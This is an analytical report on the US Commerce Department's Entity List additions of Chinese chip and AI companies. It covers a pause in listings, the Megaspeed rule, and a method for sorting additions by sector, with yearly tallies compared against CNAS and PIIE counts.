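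Other candidates are much less well known. Reuters' sources said they include Chinese suppliers of Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025, and dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Officials had identified the chip sellers as security risks, but it is unclear whether the committee had voted on them. One source argued that listing obscure companies matters more, because a US supplier may have no other way of knowing what they do.

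Reuters' sources attributed the delay to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS. They said he had sought to avoid listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the gap showed that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of CSIS compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which the government has to keep hitting new targets.

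Luck argues that a list loses value when nobody updates it. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy US electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name, and BIS had to revise the entry in 2022 and 2024. An exporter checking the new name against an old list would have found no match.

BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the missing updates. It said that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day. This has some support, since Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June concerned Entity List violations. But those cases enforce restrictions on companies already listed and do not address the companies still waiting to be added.

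Listings resumed with the Megaspeed rule of 23 November 2026, more than 13 months after the last additions. All seven companies it listed had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The rule followed public criticism from lawmakers and from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had complained that Megaspeed was not on the list.

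One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to the trade site ChinaTechNews in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A count by the parent company's nationality would therefore include at least one Chinese addition, while a count by address would include none. Neither DeepSeek nor CXMT was among the seven.

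## Sorting the additions into chip and AI sectors

BIS added at least 136 Chinese chip entities to the Entity List in 2024, all in a single rule published on 5 December. In a tally of the main listing rules, the next highest year is 2019, with 76 or 77 chip and AI entities, most of them Huawei affiliates. BIS does not label entities by sector, so these figures depend on how the person counting defines the sectors.

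### The six sectors

The simplest method is to give each entity one label based on its main activity, and to give subsidiaries the same label as their corporate group.

| Sector | What the entity mainly does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Makes network equipment and phones | Huawei |
| Foundries | Manufactures chips, including memory chips | SMIC, YMTC |
| Chipmaking equipment | Supplies the machines, materials or design software behind chip production | Naura, Empyrean |
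| AI chips | Designs processors for AI and similar computing | Biren, Sophgo |
| Supercomputing | Builds or runs supercomputers and servers, or designs processors mainly for them | Sugon, Inspur |
| AI developers | Develops AI models or software, including surveillance AI | Zhipu, SenseTime |

The remaining additions go into an "other" class, which covers quantum technology, drones, high-altitude balloons, and suppliers to Russia or Iran. In 2024 alone, CNAS counted at least 22 Chinese additions for quantum technology and 11 for the balloon programme, besides the suppliers to Russia.

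This report groups design software with equipment, though it could be a separate sector, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the two together in December 2024. The new controls covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools.

### Why BIS's stated reason is a poor guide to sector

BIS has to explain why it listed a company, but it doesn't have to say what the company sells. It listed SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial-recognition software, over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so sorting by reason would group them with the Xinjiang police bureaus listed in the same rule. YMTC makes memory chips, but according to CNAS, BIS listed it over the risk that it would divert US goods to Huawei and Hikvision. Sorting by reason would group it with trading companies that resell components.

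A single reason can also cover several kinds of business. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same reason for listing 110 entities, which was that they help to develop or produce chips for military use. The group includes toolmakers, gas suppliers and software companies. BIS gave three reasons for listing Sophgo: its work on advanced chips, its sales to Chinese public security bodies and the risk of diversion to Huawei.

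BIS's stated reason for a listing still helps classify obscure companies. BIS stated in the Federal Register (2025) that Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, whose name indicates only that it works in optics, was co-developing lithography technology for advanced chip plants. Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon, so the company belongs under chipmaking equipment.

### The count by year and sector

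The table is this report's own tally, based on the listing rules and CNAS's descriptions of them, and follows the counting rule set out earlier. The sector figures are minimums, especially before 2024, because they cover only the best-known chip and AI listings, not every rule. A dash means no reliable count is available, not zero.

| Sector | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
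|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | – | 64 | 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Foundries | 1 | – | 11 | – | 1 | – | 6–12 | 0–2 |
| Chipmaking equipment | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | 124–130 | 1–3 |
| AI chips | – | – | – | – | 21 | 13 | – | 16–21 |
| Supercomputing | – | 5 | – | 7 | – | 1 | – | 9 |
| AI developers | – | 7–8 | – | – | – | – | – | 12 |
| All six sectors | 1 | 76–77 | 21 | 7 | 23 | 14 | 136 | 40–45 |
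| Other or unsorted | – | 20 | – | 70–78 | 43–47 | 138–142 | 127 | 83–91 |

For 2021 to 2025, the last row is the year's total minus the entities assigned to a sector, so it probably includes some chip and AI companies. The 20 entities in that row for 2019 are the Xinjiang police bodies.

The only foundry added in 2018 was Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory-chip maker. In June 2019 BIS listed Sugon, which builds servers and supercomputers, along with a computing institute in Wuxi and three companies that design processors under the Hygon name. The October 2019 rule on Xinjiang lists eight technology companies, one more than CNAS describes. One of the eight, Meiya Pico, mainly sells digital-forensics tools, which is why the table gives a range for 2019.

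The 2020 foundry figure is SMIC and ten related companies.

The seven supercomputing entities added in 2021 are four national supercomputing centres and three organisations, including Phytium, that design processors for supercomputers.

BIS added YMTC and the 21 AI chip entities in December 2022. The Edge Singapore names Cambricon and several of its affiliates among the companies developing AI components or systems. The equipment maker among the additions is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which TechNode's *US adds 36 Chinese firms to trade blacklist including YMTC* (2022) describes as a vendor of chipmaking tools. TechNode also reports that most of the additions work on AI chips, while *Export restrictions imposed on 36 entities*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says "many" do. CNAS's count of 21 out of 36 fits either description.

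The only supercomputing entity counted for 2023 is Inspur Group, which BIS listed in March. The 13 AI chip entities are Biren, Moore Threads and related companies, which BIS listed in October. Biren and Moore Threads design graphics processors, the type of chip most widely used to train AI models.

In 2025, BIS published seven rules that added 131 entries under China. Three rules in January added 36, and four from March to October added 95, which matches CNAS's figure for the Trump administration. The year's total is 128 to 131 entities, depending on how many of October's three address-only entries are in China.

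The entities with a sector come from four of the seven rules:

| Rule | Entries under China | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| January, Zhipu | 11 | 10 AI developers, 1 equipment maker |
| January, Sophgo | 14 | 14 AI chips |
| March, Inspur and others | 11 | 9 supercomputing, 2 AI developers |
| September, Fudan Microelectronics and others | 23 | 2 to 7 AI chips, 2 buyers for SMIC, 14 to 19 other |

The remaining 72 entries are harder to sort. Eleven come from a rule of 6 January, 19 from the October rule that covered the Arrow companies, and 42 from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, the second of two rules from March 2025. According to the law firm Fredrikson's *Additions to Entity List*, the purposes of the two March rules include restricting high-performance computing, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and the training of Chinese military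 pilots. Some of the 42 could therefore belong under supercomputing, which would raise the 2025 figure.

In the Sophgo rule, BIS gave three of the 14 Chinese companies one name in its explanation and another in the list that follows. For example, "Wuhan Sophgo Technology" in the explanation is "Wuhan Suanneng Technology" in the list. Counting every distinct name would give 17 companies instead of 14. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* links only 11 of the companies to Sophgo, but its total of 25 for the two January rules is correct, so it seems to treat the other three as separate companies.

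### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities, 136 of them in China, two in South Korea, and one each in Japan and Singapore. BIS described them as toolmakers, chip plants and investment companies but did not publish a number for each. A tally of the names gives this split:

| Main activity | China | Elsewhere | Total |
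|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and parts for making or testing chips | 98 | 3 | 101 |
| Wafers, gases and chemicals | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Chip-design software | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Chip plants and their development centres | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Investors | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Research institutes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **136** | **4** | **140** |

The first three rows make up the chipmaking equipment sector, with 124 entities in China. A stricter definition covering only machines and parts would give 98. The business of a few small firms, such as Shanghai Lizhi Technology, is unclear from both their names and BIS's explanation. They are in the first row because BIS listed them in a group of mostly toolmakers.

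The investors and research institutes do not clearly fit any one of the six sectors. They work with both chip plants and their suppliers, so the yearly table allows for all six entities belonging to either of those two sectors.

#### Chip plants

Only four of the 140 are chip manufacturers in the ordinary sense: Wuhan Xinxin, SwaySure, Si'En Qingdao and Shenzhen Pengxinxu. The other two in that row are SMIC's research arm in Shanghai and a technology centre in Beijing. BIS listed both because they had bought or tried to buy US tools that could support advanced production at plants already on the list.

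Counting only the six additions greatly understates the rule's effect on foundries. BIS also changed 14 existing entries, 11 of them SMIC's, mostly to tighten licensing terms. SMIC itself had been eligible for case-by-case review on many items, but now faces a presumption of denial for everything except goods for making 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller size.

Nine of the new entities and seven of the existing ones also came under a new foreign direct product rule, known as Footnote 5, for companies involved in advanced chip production. The nine include all four of the new chip manufacturers but none of the toolmakers.

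#### Equipment makers

The equipment makers include most of China's best-known suppliers. TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024) names Naura, Piotech, ACM Research, PNC Process Systems and Skyverse, among others. Their machines perform steps such as etching, depositing thin films, cleaning wafers and inspecting them for defects.

BIS named many subsidiaries one by one, so the number of independent companies is much smaller. Rhodium Group's *Sanctions Tracker* (2024) matches the listed names to companies with traded shares. Using those matches and the names in the rule, five groups account for at least 50 of the 136 Chinese entities:

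- PNC Process Systems: at least 13
- Naura: 11
- Skyverse: 10
- Jiangsu Nata, which makes chemicals and gases for chip plants: 9
- Empyrean, a design-software company: 7

The Naura figure matches the company's announcement that BIS had listed it and ten subsidiaries, as reported in Yicai Global's *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies*.

Other entities have more than one possible parent. Rhodium Group links Piotech both to its own shares and to those of AMEC, another large toolmaker. BIS removed AMEC, at the company's request, from a programme that had let approved Chinese buyers receive certain US goods without individual licences, but did not add it to the Entity List in this rule.

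#### Investors

BIS listed JAC Capital, Wise Road Capital and Wingtech for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chipmaking capability and move that capability to China. All three appear here as investors for that reason, although only the first two are investment firms. Wingtech is a phone assembler that had bought the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Counting it as a foundry instead would leave two entities in the investor row.

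#### 140 or 136 Chinese companies

TechNode calls all 140 entities Chinese. Of these, 136 have addresses in China, and the other four are foreign affiliates. According to Yicai Global, Kingsemi Japan belongs to a toolmaker in Shenyang, and the companies in Singapore and South Korea are affiliates of Skyverse, ACM Research and Empyrean.

Even 140 is debatable as a count by nationality, because Rhodium Group traces ACM Research (Shanghai) and four other Chinese entities to ACM Research Inc., a US company listed on Nasdaq. A strict count by the ultimate parent's nationality would exclude these five and the Korean affiliate.

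### Companies that fit more than one sector

Huawei has the largest effect on the sector totals before 2024. It earns most of its money from network equipment and phones, so the one-label method puts its 64 entities from 2019 under telecom. But Huawei also designs Ascend AI chips. Malay Mail (2025) reports that Sophgo drew attention after a chip in an Ascend 910B system matched one that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

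Giving Huawei both labels would add 64 AI chip entities to 2019, although most of the affiliates have nothing to do with designing chips. Labelling each affiliate by its own business would be more precise. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, would move to AI chips, and the small-loan company and training school would move to "other". But this would require researching dozens of obscure subsidiaries, and it would hide that BIS was targeting one telecom group.

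**Inspur** sells servers, including AI servers, and has developed large language models. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the group China's leading provider of cloud computing and big data services, but listed its subsidiaries in March 2025 for helping develop supercomputers for military use. Servers are its main business, so supercomputing is the better label. The group adds one entity to the 2023 count and five to the 2025 count, which excludes its Taiwanese subsidiary. Fredrikson counts 54 Chinese additions in the two March rules, which list 53 entries under China, probably because it includes that subsidiary.

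The other additions in that rule show how much the labelling method matters. BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a related company for developing both large AI models and advanced computing chips. It listed the remaining four for their work on China's exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and for manufacturing for Sugon. The 11 Chinese entities produce these totals:

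| Sector | One label each | Several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | 9 | 9 |
| AI developers | 2 | 7 |
| AI chips | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 18 |

Giving each entity several labels is better for finding every company involved in AI. With only one label each, a search for AI developers would miss Inspur. But when entities have several labels, the sector figures add up to more than the number of entities. One label per entity is therefore better for a yearly series, as long as it comes with a note on the large groups it simplifies.

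**Buyers acting for SMIC** are hard to classify because they deal in equipment, but the equipment is for a foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) for acquiring US chipmaking equipment for two listed SMIC companies without a licence. The table therefore gives 0 to 2 foundries and 1 to 3 equipment makers for 2025, but counts the two companies once in the overall figure.

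The same rule added seven **Fudan Microelectronics** entities. BIS linked all seven to advanced computing and chip manufacturing or distribution, but said only two, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, were involved in producing high-performance chips for uses such as AI. The AI chip count is two if each company is classified on its own evidence, or seven if subsidiaries are classified with the group.

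Four NetForward companies, also in the September rule, are in the "other" class. Three have "Microelectronics" in their names, so a keyword search would label them chip companies. The only reason BIS gave for listing them was a risk that they would evade export controls and divert goods to listed parties, which could apply equally to a distributor.

### Checking the result against CNAS and PIIE

CNAS's semiconductor count for 2024 is 132, four fewer than the number of entities the December rule alone placed under China. The two counts measure different things because CNAS sorts entities by BIS's stated reason for listing them, not by what they do.

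The four missing entities may be the four companies of the Huafeng group, which makes chip-testing equipment. BIS listed them over the risk that they would divert US goods to parties already on the list, not for making chips or chipmaking tools. Leaving them out of the 136 gives 132. This explanation works only if CNAS put no Chinese entity from any other 2024 rule in its semiconductor category, which is possible but not certain.

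CNAS's count of 16 Chinese entities under the new foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also matches the nine new and seven existing entities in the December rule. For January 2025, the tally includes 25 chip and AI entities in China, or 27 with Sophgo's two Singapore affiliates. This is consistent with CNAS's statement that such entities made up most of that month's 40 additions.

The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) assigns its own sector labels, which are best compared with other trackers' labels company by company. Two trackers that list the same entities can still report different sector shares if they use different totals or labels. The 136 chip entities added in 2024 are 52 percent of that year's Chinese additions but 26 percent of additions from all countries. Moving Huawei from telecom to AI chips would change both sectors' shares for 2019.
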